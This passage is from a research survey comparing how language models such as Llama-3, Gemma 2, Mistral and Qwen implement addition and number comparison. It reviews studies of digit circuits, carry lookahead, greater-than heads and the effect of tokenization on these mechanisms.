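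The abstract is right in general terms, since all four models have neurons that respond mainly to the digits in one position, and swapping them can change one digit of the answer. The 2026 summary is right about the algorithm within a single forward pass if we count only circuits that produce a digit of the answer. The multi-digit models produce three digits in parallel, and Gemma produces one. The study's appendix also counts Gemma's tens circuit, which brings Gemma's total to two.

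The researchers did not search Gemma's second and third passes, so none of these descriptions covers them. The "hundreds circuit" may be a circuit for whatever digit comes next, in which case the same neurons would also produce the 7 and the 8. If Gemma instead uses different neurons for each digit, it would have separate circuits for the three positions, as the Llama models do, but spread over three passes.

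A much smaller model provides a precedent for the second possibility. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add and to write its answers one digit at a time. The model handled the digits in independent streams and used different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. But it was trained only on addition, so it is weak evidence about Gemma.

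### How far ahead single-digit models look

The probing results in *The Lookahead Limitation* show a similar contrast. Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes to read each digit of a three-digit sum from the activations at the equals sign, this time with carries included. In Llama-3 8B, the probes could read all three digits. In Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-7B, they read the first digit accurately, the second less well, and the last with less than 24% accuracy at every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. Baeumel and colleagues reported the same pattern for the older Gemma-7B in the first version of the paper.

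One hypothesis is that language models use a one-digit lookahead. To write the hundreds digit, a model adds the hundreds digits of the operands and estimates the carry from the tens digits, but ignores the units. This is usually enough. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there is a carry whatever the units are. If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, there is none. The method fails only if they add up to exactly 9, as in 147 + 255, where the carry from 7 + 5 turns the 9 into a 10 and makes the hundreds digit a 4. According to the hypothesis, the model then picks one of the two possible carries at random.

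To test this, the researchers wrote 100 problems for each kind of carry and measured how often the models got the first digit right:

| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 9 | No | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Less than 9 | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| More than 9 | No | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
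| Exactly 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% | 100% |
| Exactly 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% | 100% |

The single-digit models make most of their errors where the hypothesis predicts. Llama-3 has no difficulty with these cases because it writes the whole answer in one token.

But the last two rows also show that the single-digit models make some use of the units. A model that ignored them could not tell these two kinds of problem apart, so it would add a carry equally often in both, and its accuracies in the two rows would sum to 100%. The actual sums are 143% for Gemma 2 2B, 148% for Mistral and 174% for Gemma 2 9B.

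Accuracy on ordinary additions supports this. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a one-digit lookahead would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible sums of the tens digits as equally likely. In fact, a sum of 9 is the most common, occurring in one in ten pairs of random digits. Over all additions with three-digit operands and sums, a model that ignored the units could get at most about 96% of first digits right. Gemma 2 9B got 98.8% right.

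The model may still make some use of the units digits, even though probes for the last digit did poorly. To write the 4 in 402, it only has to represent that 7 and 5 add up to at least 10, not that the answer ends in 2. A probe that could detect only whether there is a carry would predict the last digit correctly 19% of the time, within the range that Baeumel and colleagues observed. A probe trained on the carry itself would be a better test.

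Other work also suggests that single-digit models can process longer carries to some extent. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (2025) describes attention heads that process carries of different lengths. An intervention during inference raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on 20-digit additions from 2% to 38%.

Llama-3 has a similar limit when the answer doesn't fit in one token. It splits 111382 + 111634 into groups of three digits and writes the sum as 223 and then 016. To write the first token correctly, it needs the carry from 382 + 634. The hundreds digits here add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the tens digits. On 100 problems of this kind, Llama-3 8B's accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply. Llama-3 70B got that digit right 48% of the time, compared with 67% when the hundreds digits alone produced the carry.

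The lookahead hypothesis can therefore be restated for any tokenizer as the claim that a model computes the token it is writing and reliably accounts for about one digit beyond it. This version fits the errors of both kinds of model. However, the only causal evidence from inside a model is for Gemma's carry circuit, while the evidence from Llama-3 consists of wrong answers.

Baeumel and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on sums of up to 11 numbers. With more operands, the carry can take more values and the tens digits determine it less often. For four operands, they predict an accuracy of 88% on the first digit. Gemma and Mistral stayed below the predicted limit and fell further with more operands. This is weaker evidence than the sums of 9, because longer additions are also harder for other reasons. In the first version of the paper, Llama-3 solved only 26% of additions with five operands,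 not much more than Mistral's 20% and Gemma-7B's 15%.

### Heuristic neurons as parts of digit circuits

Researchers have described addition in Llama-3 8B both as a bag of heuristics and as a set of digit circuits, in roughly the same layers. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics are partly fragments of the circuits. If so, a neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may belong to the units circuit, since such results end in 4 or 9, and a neuron for results from 200 to 290 may belong to a circuit for the higher digits.

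Baeumel and colleagues looked at the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit position in each of layers 15 to 24, 600 in all, and plotted each neuron's average activation for every pair of digits. One neuron in the units circuit is active for even results, one in the hundreds circuit for results from 900 to 999, and one in the tens circuit when the first operand has a 0 in the tens place. They write that many neurons show such patterns, but they give no count and describe the analysis as preliminary.

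The match between heuristic and circuit is also partly a product of the method. Whether a result is even depends only on its units digit, so a neuron that responds to even results will score highly for that digit and end up in the units circuit. The researchers did not remove or swap individual neurons to see whether each affects only one digit. And if their neurons are entries of the MLP's output, they are different objects from the heuristic neurons they are supposed to explain.

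Some heuristics do not fit into a digit circuit because they depend on more than one digit. Whether a number falls between 150 and 180 depends on its hundreds and tens digits. Its remainder after division by 7 or 13 depends on every digit, and the remainders after division by 20, 50 or 100 that Feucht and colleagues found depend on the last two.

Conversely, a digit circuit could be nothing more than the heuristics that happen to affect one digit. Suppose that Llama-3 has only heuristics, some for even results or remainders on division by 5 and others for broad ranges. Copying the first kind from another problem would mostly change the last digit of the answer, and copying the second kind would mostly change the first digit, so the swap experiments would still succeed. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers could swap the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified, one type at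 a time, and count how many digits each type changes.

The arithmetic of 226 − 68 suggested that, in single-digit models, neurons for even results should matter for the last digit but not the first. The Gemma result agrees with the prediction for the first digit. A neuron that responded strongly to even results would have a high Fisher score for the units digit, and Gemma has no such neurons in the first pass. The prediction for the last digit remains untested because it concerns the later pass in which Gemma writes that digit.

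### Differences other than tokenization

The comparison of circuits includes only one single-digit model, Gemma, so some of the differences may come from its training data or architecture rather than its tokens. For example, information about the operands reaches the equals sign about two-thirds of the way through Gemma's layers but only halfway through Llama-3 8B's, and single-digit tokens are not an obvious cause of this difference.

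The absence of a units circuit is easier to connect to tokenization, because a model that writes one digit at a time rarely needs the units digits in its first pass. In the probing study, Mistral-7B has almost the same architecture as Llama-3 8B, with 32 layers and 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, but its results resemble Gemma's. Architecture is therefore unlikely to explain why the last digit is readable in Llama-3 but not in Mistral or Gemma, although training data still could. Applying the Fisher scores and swaps to Mistral would show whether its circuits also resemble Gemma's.

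Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to classify. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at about 92. Another detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes sums that end in 5. Together they single out 95. The tens digit has no separate pathway and comes from the rough estimate. Because that estimate covers the whole sum, it already includes the carry from 6 + 9, so the model does not have to pass the carry from one digit to the next.

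Lindsey and colleagues do not say how Claude 3.5 Haiku's tokenizer splits numbers, but the model probably writes 95 as one token. They found that both pathways contribute to the output at the equals sign. If the model wrote single digits, its next token there would be 9, and a feature for sums ending in 5 would not directly help it choose that token. If 95 is one token, the model's similarity to Llama-3 is further evidence about multi-digit models and does not show that the mechanism exists in single-digit models like Gemma.

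## Greater-than compared across model families

The addition studies suggest that tokenization matters when a model has to write a number. A comparison can be answered with a single word, so the output doesn't depend on how a model splits numbers. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (ACL Student Research Workshop, 2026), Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues used such a task to look for greater-than circuits in six models from three families. They found similar circuits in four Qwen models, but not in Llama-3-8B or Gemma 2 9B. Gemma splits numbers into digits just as Qwen does, so input tokenization cannot be the whole reason for the difference.

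### One question for six models

The prompts are questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", which the model should answer with Yes or No. All six models got between 98.1% and 99.8% right. Bhardia and colleagues paired each question with a version that swaps the two numbers, such as "Is 1987 > 1923?" The swapped version has the opposite answer, but its length and the role of each position stay the same, whichever tokenizer the model uses.

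The researchers patched activations from one version into the other and measured the change in the difference between the Yes and No logits. Within the numbers, the positions that mattered in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma were the first digit of each number. In Llama, they were the first token of each number, such as 192 and 198. Bhardia and colleagues describe this as sensitivity to the most significant digit, but Llama's first token also contains the next two digits.

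Unlike GPT-2, a single-digit model has to move on to the next digit when the first digits tie. This difference is easy to overlook because most comparisons of four-digit numbers don't require that step. If two different numbers are drawn at random, their first digits determine which is larger 89% of the time, and their first three digits do so 99.9% of the time. A single-digit model that compared only the first digits, and guessed when they were equal, would be right in about 94% of cases. The six models do better than that, so on random numbers they would have to resolve most ties as well. But ties would make up only a ninth of the data, so a circuit found by averaging over all the pairs would mostly reflect the other eight-ninths.

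### Two heads and two branches in Qwen2.5-3B

Bhardia and colleagues give the fullest account for Qwen2.5-3B. When they patched its attention heads one at a time, heads 5 and 7 in layer 24 scored well above the others. With four-digit numbers, these two heads scored 0.37 and 0.20, and the next-highest score was 0.07.

The same two heads ranked highest for both two-digit and eight-digit numbers, and their scores rose with number length. The model therefore uses these heads regardless of how many tokens a number has. Llama would allow a more direct test because it represents a two-digit number as one token and a four-digit number as two, but its published head scores cover only four-digit numbers.

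Path patching showed that both heads receive input from head 12 in layer 20, which receives input from a head in layer 19. To trace the heads' output, the researchers used direct logit attribution, which applies the logit lens calculation to measure how far a neuron favours one answer over the other. Head 5 contributes most to a neuron in layer 30 that favours one answer, and head 7 contributes most to a neuron in layer 31 that favours the other. Bhardia and colleagues therefore describe separate branches for Yes and No.

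They also ran steering tests, pushing a model's activations along the main direction of a head's output to see whether that direction controls the answer. Steering can show that later layers use a signal, but not that the head created it, because steering would have the same effect if the head only passed on the result of an earlier comparison.

### How similar the Qwen models are

The table gives each model's highest-scoring head on four-digit numbers. The last column shows the combined score of the top two heads as a fraction of the total for the top ten. This fraction is only a rough measure of concentration, since the effects of separate patches need not be additive.

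| Model | Tokens for 1923 | Top head | Its score | Next score | Share of top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 · 9 · 2 · 3 | Layer 24, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 · 9 · 2 · 3 | Layer 18, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 33% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 · 9 · 2 · 3 | Layer 17, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 · 9 · 2 · 3 | Layer 22, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 192 · 3 | Layer 15, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 47% |
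| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 1 · 9 · 2 · 3 | Layer 25, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 30% |

The two smallest Qwen models match best. In Qwen3-1.7B, a head in layer 13 feeds one in layer 15, which feeds the top two heads in layer 17, the same arrangement as in Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers report neurons for both answers in Qwen3-1.7B too, although one of these neurons depends most on a head outside the model's top ten.

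The evidence is weaker for the two larger models. The strongest connection between heads scores 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B. The connections listed for Qwen3-4B also involve head 6 in layer 22, while the top-scoring head is head 5. Bhardia and colleagues list no individual neurons for either model. They call the circuit structure within the Qwen family highly consistent but show the complete path from heads to neurons only in the two smallest models.

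### An earlier signal in Llama and Gemma

The families differ mainly in when the answer becomes visible. Bhardia and colleagues projected the residual stream onto its two main dimensions and looked for the layer at which Yes and No questions form separate groups. In Qwen2.5-7B, the groups are mixed at the input to layer 18 and separate at the input to layer 19, so the layer 18 head seems to write the signal.

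In Llama, the groups are separate by layer 13, before the top head in layer 15. In Gemma, they begin to separate around layer 18, well before the top head in layer 25, and become more distinct in later layers. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the top heads in these two models pass on or amplify an existing signal.

They also conclude that the computation in both models is spread over many heads. Gemma's scores support this, since its top head barely exceeds the next few, but Llama's don't. Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as much as its second, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models, and its top two heads' share is within the Qwen range.

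Bhardia and colleagues saw no clearly separate group of heads in Llama or Gemma, so they did not trace connections or neurons in those models. Their evidence of a different mechanism therefore consists of head scores and projections. They acknowledge that both models may contain a greater-than circuit that their methods could not isolate.

### A comparison before layer 18

The projections could also miss a signal, because the two main dimensions capture only the largest variation in the activations. A result can also exist at one token position before it reaches another. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that the comparison happens earlier in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of one of the six models.

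Hindupur and colleagues gave the model an example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", and then asked for the maximum of two other numbers. By layer 13 of 28, the model represents the size of each number along a single direction at the position of its last digit. When they patched the first number along this direction, the model changed its answer as predicted in 94% of held-out cases.

A head in layer 14 then copies the first number's size to the second number's position. MLP neurons in that layer respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and some compare them within such a range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a signal of which number is larger. Preventing just 12 neurons in the two layers from responding to a patch made the patch much less effective.

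If Qwen2.5-7B does the same on the Yes-or-No question, its layer 18 head may only move a result that has been available at the second number since layer 15. The families would then differ in when the result reaches the end of the prompt, and the Qwen heads would pass on a signal, as the heads in Llama and Gemma do. This is an inference from a different prompt, though one detail supports it. When Hindupur and colleagues gave the model three numbers, a head in layer 20 brought the result to the last position, and two of the four top heads in the Yes-or-No task are also in layer 20.

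The mechanism also resembles the one in GPT-2. In both models, a head copies the earlier number to a later position, and neurons that each cover part of the range combine to produce a comparison. The general description of the greater-than circuit therefore fits at least one model that takes single digits as input.

In the next step, however, GPT-2's MLPs promote the tokens for all later years, while Qwen's neurons indicate which of the two numbers is larger so that the model can copy it. GPT-2 cannot copy its answer in year completion because the end year is not in the prompt. Qwen seems to copy one digit at a time. In one experiment, the model had to choose between 55 and 33, and Hindupur and colleagues replaced the activation at the last digit of 33 with one from a prompt containing 70. The model switched to the second number but answered 30, taking the 3 from 33 and the 0 from 70.

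These experiments also leave out ties. The model correctly compared all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers, but for patching the researchers used only numbers with different first digits, so they could read the effect from the first digit of the answer.

### Gemma and Qwen as a test of input tokenization

Reading single digits is not enough to produce the circuit found in Qwen. Gemma and the Qwen models both read numbers one digit at a time, while Llama splits them differently, but the results do not group the models this way. The signal appears at a similar depth in Gemma and Llama, since the groups begin to separate 43% of the way through Gemma's layers and are separate 41% of the way through Llama's. In Qwen2.5-7B, this happens after 68%. Llama's scores are about as concentrated as those of the Qwen models, and Gemma's are the least concentrated.

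Tokenization could still be one cause of the differences. Llama is the only model in the study with multi-digit tokens, so they may explain why its circuit differs from Qwen's, even if something else explains why Gemma's does. A Qwen-like circuit in another model with multi-digit tokens would count against this, but nobody has looked for one in a second such family yet.

The study also does not test how the tokenization of output numbers affects circuits, because every answer is Yes or No. Baeumel and colleagues attribute the differences between digit circuits to output tokens. A model that answers Yes or No never has to choose a tens digit before a units digit, so similar circuits in this task would not contradict their explanation.

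The grouping has other possible explanations. Bhardia and colleagues label only Llama and Gemma as instruction-tuned, so the families may also differ in type of training. The comparison includes only one Llama model and one Gemma model, and its four Qwen models come from one developer, so differences in training data or architecture could also produce the pattern.

The models may also respond differently to the wording of the question. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different phrasings. The circuits clustered by phrasing, including for greater-than in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In a grammar task, the circuits for two groups of phrasings shared almost no connections. One model could therefore use different circuits for a yes-or-no question and a year completion,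 so a difference between Qwen's circuit and GPT-2's need not come from tokenization.

### Concentration among models with two-digit year tokens

The number of heads a model relies on also varies when the prompts are tokenized the same way. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on year completion, using only prompts in which every word and number part is a single token in all three models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token.

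The experiment selected the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the last two digits of the start year, and replaced each head's output with its average. All three models had scored 99.6% beforehand. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and about 1 in OLMo. Removing random heads from the same layers made almost no difference.

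Removing the selected heads from OLMo had an effect that does not show up in accuracy. It reduced the gap between the average logits of later and earlier years from about 5 to 3, but a later year was still the most likely answer. The heads were selected by where they attend rather than by what they contribute, so the selection may have missed others that OLMo uses.

*Beyond Patching* reports a smaller contrast of the same kind. Greater-than is concentrated in two heads in GPT-2 small but spread over five heads and an MLP component in Pythia-160M, though both models use two-digit year tokens. The difference in concentration between Qwen and Gemma therefore does not call for a special explanation of either model, and would not even if their tokenizers differed.

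### Year completion in each model's own tokens

No published study seems to compare year completion across tokenization schemes using prompts suited to each model's tokens. The three-model experiment just described comes closest, but all of its models use two-digit year tokens.

A design based on the tokenizers' rules could give Pythia, Gemma and Qwen the original prompt ending in "17", but Llama's prompt would have to stop at "to the year".

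A researcher could still use the probability difference and cutoff sharpness that Hanna and colleagues defined for GPT-2 for all the models, because the probability of a year is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated after the tokens before it. Scoring all the years from 1700 to 1799 would take 11 runs of a single-digit model, one for the tens digit and one after each of the ten possible tens digits. Llama would also need 11 runs, one for the three-digit token and one after each token from 170 to 179. Llama's probabilities would have to be rescaled to add up to one over the hundred years, since the model could also produce a year in another century.

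A second prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 173", would isolate the effect of input tokenization. Llama tokenizes the start year as 173 · 2 and the unfinished end year as 173, while Gemma and Qwen tokenize them as 1 · 7 · 3 · 2 and 1 · 7 · 3. All three models should output a single digit above 2. Because the text and the possible answers are the same for every model, the tokenizers change only how the years are split in the input. Every example of this prompt is also a tie, a case that has little effect on the averages in the Yes-or-No study.

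Researchers could then replace the 2 with an 8 and trace which components change the answer. Llama and the single-digit models might well use similar circuits here, because the digit that matters is a separate token in all of them. A fair test would use only base models and include several families for each tokenization scheme. It would first measure how much circuits vary among families that share a scheme.

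## Experiments that change only the tokenization

Llama-3, Gemma 2 and Qwen differ in training data and architecture as well as in how they split numbers, so comparisons between them cannot isolate the effect of tokenization. To do that, researchers have to train their own models or change the input to an existing one. Two studies from 2026 that trained transformers from scratch on addition with different tokenizations explain a good deal about why the tokens matter. Experiments that change the input to existing models have so far measured only accuracy.

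### Four versions of one addition model

A language model normally uses the same tokenizer for input and output, so comparing Llama-3 with Gemma 2 cannot show whether input or output tokenization makes the difference. Baeumel and colleagues separated the two in the paper that also contains their survey of 120 studies. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition, including some that take whole-number tokens as input and produce single-digit tokens as output, or the reverse.

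All the models share a vocabulary of 1,003 tokens: the numbers from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and a filler. Models with single-digit input use only the tokens 0 to 9 for their operands, while models with whole-number input use the full range. All four conditions therefore have the same architecture, with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 as many as Llama-3-8B. Baeumel and colleagues trained 720 of these models, with ten random starting points for each combination of tokenization and training settings.

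They argue that the output tokens set the task for each forward pass. A model that writes 578 as one token has to pick it from 1,000 candidates, so a random guess succeeds 1 time in 1,000. A model that writes digits has a 1 in 10 chance in each of three passes. The chance of guessing the whole answer is the same, but the training signal arrives in a different form. Training minimizes a loss, which for the two kinds of model is

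whole number: −log p(578)

single digits: −log p(first digit) − log p(second digit) − log p(third digit)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and the digit model sees the correct earlier digits when it predicts the next one. If the whole-number model favours 579, the loss is just as high as if it had favoured 103 with the same confidence. It gets no credit for two correct digits. In the digit model, each digit has its own term, so an error in one leaves the reward for the others intact.

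Ordinary addition would have obscured this contrast, because the first digit of a sum can depend on carries from digits that the model writes later. Baeumel and colleagues therefore reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The model then starts with the units, as in the school method, and each digit of the sum depends only on the current and earlier digits of the two numbers. They also repeated the experiment with the digits in normal order.

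The table shows the share of unseen problems that the best models solved. Each figure is an average over the best checkpoints (saved copies of the models) in that condition, five for the reversed order and four for the normal order.

| Input | Output | Tokens, shown in normal order | Reversed order | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 3 · 4 · 7 · + · 2 · 3 · 1 · = · 5 · 7 · 8 | 100% | 100% |
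| Digits | Whole number | 3 · 4 · 7 · + · 2 · 3 · 1 · = · 578 | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 347 · + · 231 · = · 5 · 7 · 8 | 98.6% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 347 · + · 231 · = · 578 | 85.3% | 89.9% |

### Accuracy depends on both sides

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how the output is tokenized and hardly on how the input is. Their training curves support this. With one fixed set of training settings, the models that write numbers digit by digit learned quickly and reliably from all ten starting points, while the models that write each number as a single token did not, however their input was tokenized.

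The pattern is less clear in the best checkpoints. In the reversed order, switching the output from digits to whole numbers lowers performance by 1.1 percentage points if the input is digits and by 13.3 if it is whole numbers. Switching the input lowers it by 1.4 points with digit output and by 13.6 with whole-number output. The two sides therefore matter about equally here, and the model does badly only when both use whole numbers. The best models with digit input and whole-number output used different settings from those in the curves, with a learning rate ten times as high, so tuning partly explains the difficulty this combination had in the curves.

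With the digits in normal order, the output matters more, as the paper claims. But differences of a few points are not reliable here. The two results in the last row differ by almost five points even though the task is the same, because reversing the digits only renames the tokens for a model that reads and writes each number as a single token.

Digit input probably helps because it gives the model structure that it would otherwise have to discover. In a whole-number model, the vectors for 347 and 357 start out random and unrelated, so the model has to learn from training that the two numbers share their first and last digits. The errors of the whole-number models fit this explanation. These models had learned the approximate size of a sum before they had learned its units digit. In the reversed-order experiment, they got 96% of hundreds digits right but only 86% of units digits, and nearly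 every wrong answer had a wrong units digit.

Larger models show the same advantage for single-digit tokens, though this experiment did not separate the effects of input and output tokenization. *Number Cookbook* (2024) trained models with 0.9 billion parameters on integer addition, decimal addition and multiplication, using tokens of up to one, two or three digits. Single-digit tokenization gave the best results on all three tasks.

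### What the models compute before they write

The result about the models' internals matters more for the question of circuits. Baeumel and colleagues propose the minimal computation hypothesis, which holds that a model works out what its current output token requires and that training doesn't directly push it to work out more. At the equals sign, a model that writes one digit at a time should therefore represent only the first digit of the answer, while a model that writes the whole number as one token should represent all three.

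The word "direct" is needed because later positions in a transformer can read from the equals sign. The loss on the second digit therefore also affects what the model learns to compute at the equals sign, and training could in principle teach it to prepare the second digit there and retrieve it later. Only experiments can show whether it does.

Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at the equals sign, with a separate probe for each digit and layer. In the reversed order, the results depended on how the model tokenized its output. The probes could recover the units digit in both kinds of model that write digits, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance at every layer. In both kinds that write whole numbers, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. The units digit was harder to recover in the model that uses whole numbers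 for both input and output, which is unsurprising because that model often gets this digit wrong.

More flexible probes with a hidden layer gave nearly the same results. In models with whole-number input and digit output, these probes detected some trace of the later digits in the middle layers but not in the last layer. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the probes were doing part of the addition themselves.

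The small-model result is the best available evidence that the tokens can cause the contrast between Llama-3 and Gemma 2, because the small models differ only in their tokens. Llama-3 and Gemma 2 differ in data and architecture, which could also explain why Gemma had no units circuit in its first pass.

### Carries force the model to look ahead

In the normal order, which the released models use, the loss still rewards only the current digit, but because of carries the model cannot get that digit right without some information about the later ones. The probes now found more. Their accuracy in the last layer, for the two kinds of model that write digits, was:

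| Input | Digit of the answer | Reversed order | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Second | 11% | 29% |
| Digits | Third | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | Second | 12% | 69% |
| Whole numbers | Third | 18% | 56% |

The first two rows resemble the results for Gemma 2 and Mistral, where probes read the second digit less well than the first and could hardly read the last. Detecting a carry is enough to predict the digit 19% of the time, as with Gemma's last digit, so a carry alone would explain much of this. The observed 29% is higher, but far below what a full calculation of the digit would give. All four checkpoints in this condition solved every test problem, so such partial information was enough to add correctly.

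The last two rows do not fit the claim that internal representations follow the output alone. Both kinds of model write digits and both solved all the test problems, but the one that reads whole numbers had much more of the answer available at the equals sign. Perhaps a model can more easily add two numbers in one step when each arrives as a single vector, even if it only needs to output the first digit next. No major language model combines whole-number input with digit output, but the result shows that output tokens alone are not enough to predict what a model represents when the addition involves carries.

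Baeumel and colleagues note that their experiment covers one task in tiny models, and that they cannot say how large the effects would be in a language model that learns arithmetic as a small part of its training. A failed probe also shows only that information is hard to decode, and the information may still be present in another form.

The experiment did not look for circuits either. A next step would be to apply the Fisher scores and swaps from *Modular Arithmetic* to these four kinds of model. If output tokens produce digit-position circuits, the whole-number models should have three such circuits at the equals sign, whatever their input. Each model has 4,096 MLP neurons, few enough to test individually, and takes about half an hour to train.

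### Sums modulo 1,000

A second study, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), explains how tokenization could affect the heuristics for remainders. It examines when a model's vectors for number tokens contain information about remainders. Most of the paper is about models trained on ordinary text, but one part covers transformers with about 300 million parameters that were trained only on addition.

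Some of these models added numbers of up to nine digits, which take up to three tokens because each token holds up to three digits. The others added only numbers whose sum was at most 999, so both operands and the answer were single tokens. Fu and colleagues trained both kinds with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, which adjust a model's weights in different ways, and used two random starting points for each.

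The models for long numbers all learned similar vectors. A linear probe could predict a number's remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly from its token's vector. The numbers also lay around a circle in order of their last digit, so a probe restricted to positions on a circle identified that digit with 84% accuracy. The same probe reached 11%, about chance, in a model trained on three-digit sums.

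The three-digit models had no consistent structure. Those trained with Muon had periodic patterns in their vectors, but at intervals unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, the outcome depended on the starting point. One model first fitted its training problems and began to solve new ones only after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while the other never learned to solve new ones.

Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what happens when a sum exceeds its token. Suppose that the last groups of two long numbers are 382 and 634. They add up to 1,016, so the model has to write 016 and carry a 1. It has to write the same token when the groups are 008 and 008. In general, each token of the answer satisfies

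*c* = (*a* + *b* + carry) mod 1000

where *a* and *b* are the tokens in the same place in the operands. On a number line, 16 and 1,016 are far apart. On a circle with 1,000 positions they coincide, so circular features suit this task. A remainder modulo 1,000 also fixes the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, because these numbers divide 1,000. Since the models use the same vector to read a token and to write it, the demands of the output shape the vectors directly.

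When sums never exceed 999, addition modulo 1,000 never wraps around, and the training problems would be the same under addition modulo 1,111. Nothing in the task favours a circle of 1,000 over a plain number line, so the optimizer and the starting point determine what the model learns.

The long and short problems also differ in size and number, so this first comparison does not isolate the effect of tokenization. Fu and colleagues came closer by training models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one that splits numbers into groups of three digits and one that turns most six-digit numbers into single tokens. Only the three-digit tokenizer produced the periodic features. This comparison is still imperfect, because a vocabulary for six-digit numbers needs about a thousand times as many tokens, and each token appears less often in training.

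Fu and colleagues complicated this explanation by training models on addition in other number bases. In base 15, the features followed remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, which fits the explanation. In base 16, no such features appeared, although column addition wraps around just as it does in base 10. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 is 2 × 5 and 15 is 3 × 5, so sums in those bases split into smaller independent problems, whereas 16 has only the prime factor 2. If they are right, circular features require both addition that wraps around and a base with at least two different prime factors.

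The formula assumes that the tokens of both operands and the answer line up by place value. Llama-3's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it guarantees this only if all three numbers have the same number of digits. In 1,732 + 25, for example, 1,732 is split into 173 and 2, 25 is a single token, and the answer, 1,757, is split into 175 and 7. Neither 175 nor 7 is the sum of the corresponding operand tokens.

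### Where the two studies agree

Both studies trained models on nearly the same task, three-digit addition with whole numbers as input and output, and both found it surprisingly hard to learn. Baeumel and colleagues found training unreliable, and their best models reached 85% accuracy. AdamW led to a general solution in one of Fu and colleagues' models but not in another. The two papers also agree on the kind of structure that is missing. In Baeumel and colleagues' whole-number model, circular probes on the digits of the answer failed, even though simpler probes had partly succeeded.

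Fu and colleagues use "multi-token" to mean that a long number is split into several three-digit tokens, not into single digits, so the studies are closer than the term may suggest. Their results compare two settings that both occur in Llama-3, depending on the length of the numbers. By the same reasoning, a model that writes numbers one digit at a time should develop features for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, because each digit of a sum is a sum modulo 10.

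The explanations differ more than the findings do. Fu and colleagues attribute circular features to sums that wrap around, while Baeumel and colleagues attribute what a model represents to the size of its output tokens. One of Baeumel and colleagues' models, with digit input and whole-number output, fits neither account well. Its answers never wrap around, yet circular probes could recover the answer's digits from it. They could not do so from the model with whole-number input and output. So digit input can apparently lead to circular features too, and the input affected a result that, by Baeumel and colleagues' account, should have depended only on the output.

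The case studies of Llama-3's heuristics used problems whose operands and answers are single tokens. A model that learned arithmetic only from such problems might never acquire neurons for remainders. But Llama-3 has also seen longer numbers, and models can learn periodic number features from ordinary text, so it could have acquired these neurons in other ways. All the intervals that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) divide 1,000, as one would expect if adding in groups of three digits had helped produce them. This is weak evidence, because these intervals are equally natural for anything written in decimal digits.

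### Splitting numbers differently in a trained model

A researcher can give an existing model the same number in different tokens, without training a new model. Singh and Strouse (2024) did this in *Tokenization counts* with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which group digits in threes from the left. They could send the models only text, so they added commas to force a grouping from the right. On additions with operands of seven to nine digits, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

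Commas could also help because large numbers are usually written with them, or because they lengthen the text, which gives a model more passes in which to calculate. Singh and Strouse tested both explanations. Other separators, such as a hash sign, worked almost as well as commas. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, nor did extra spaces.

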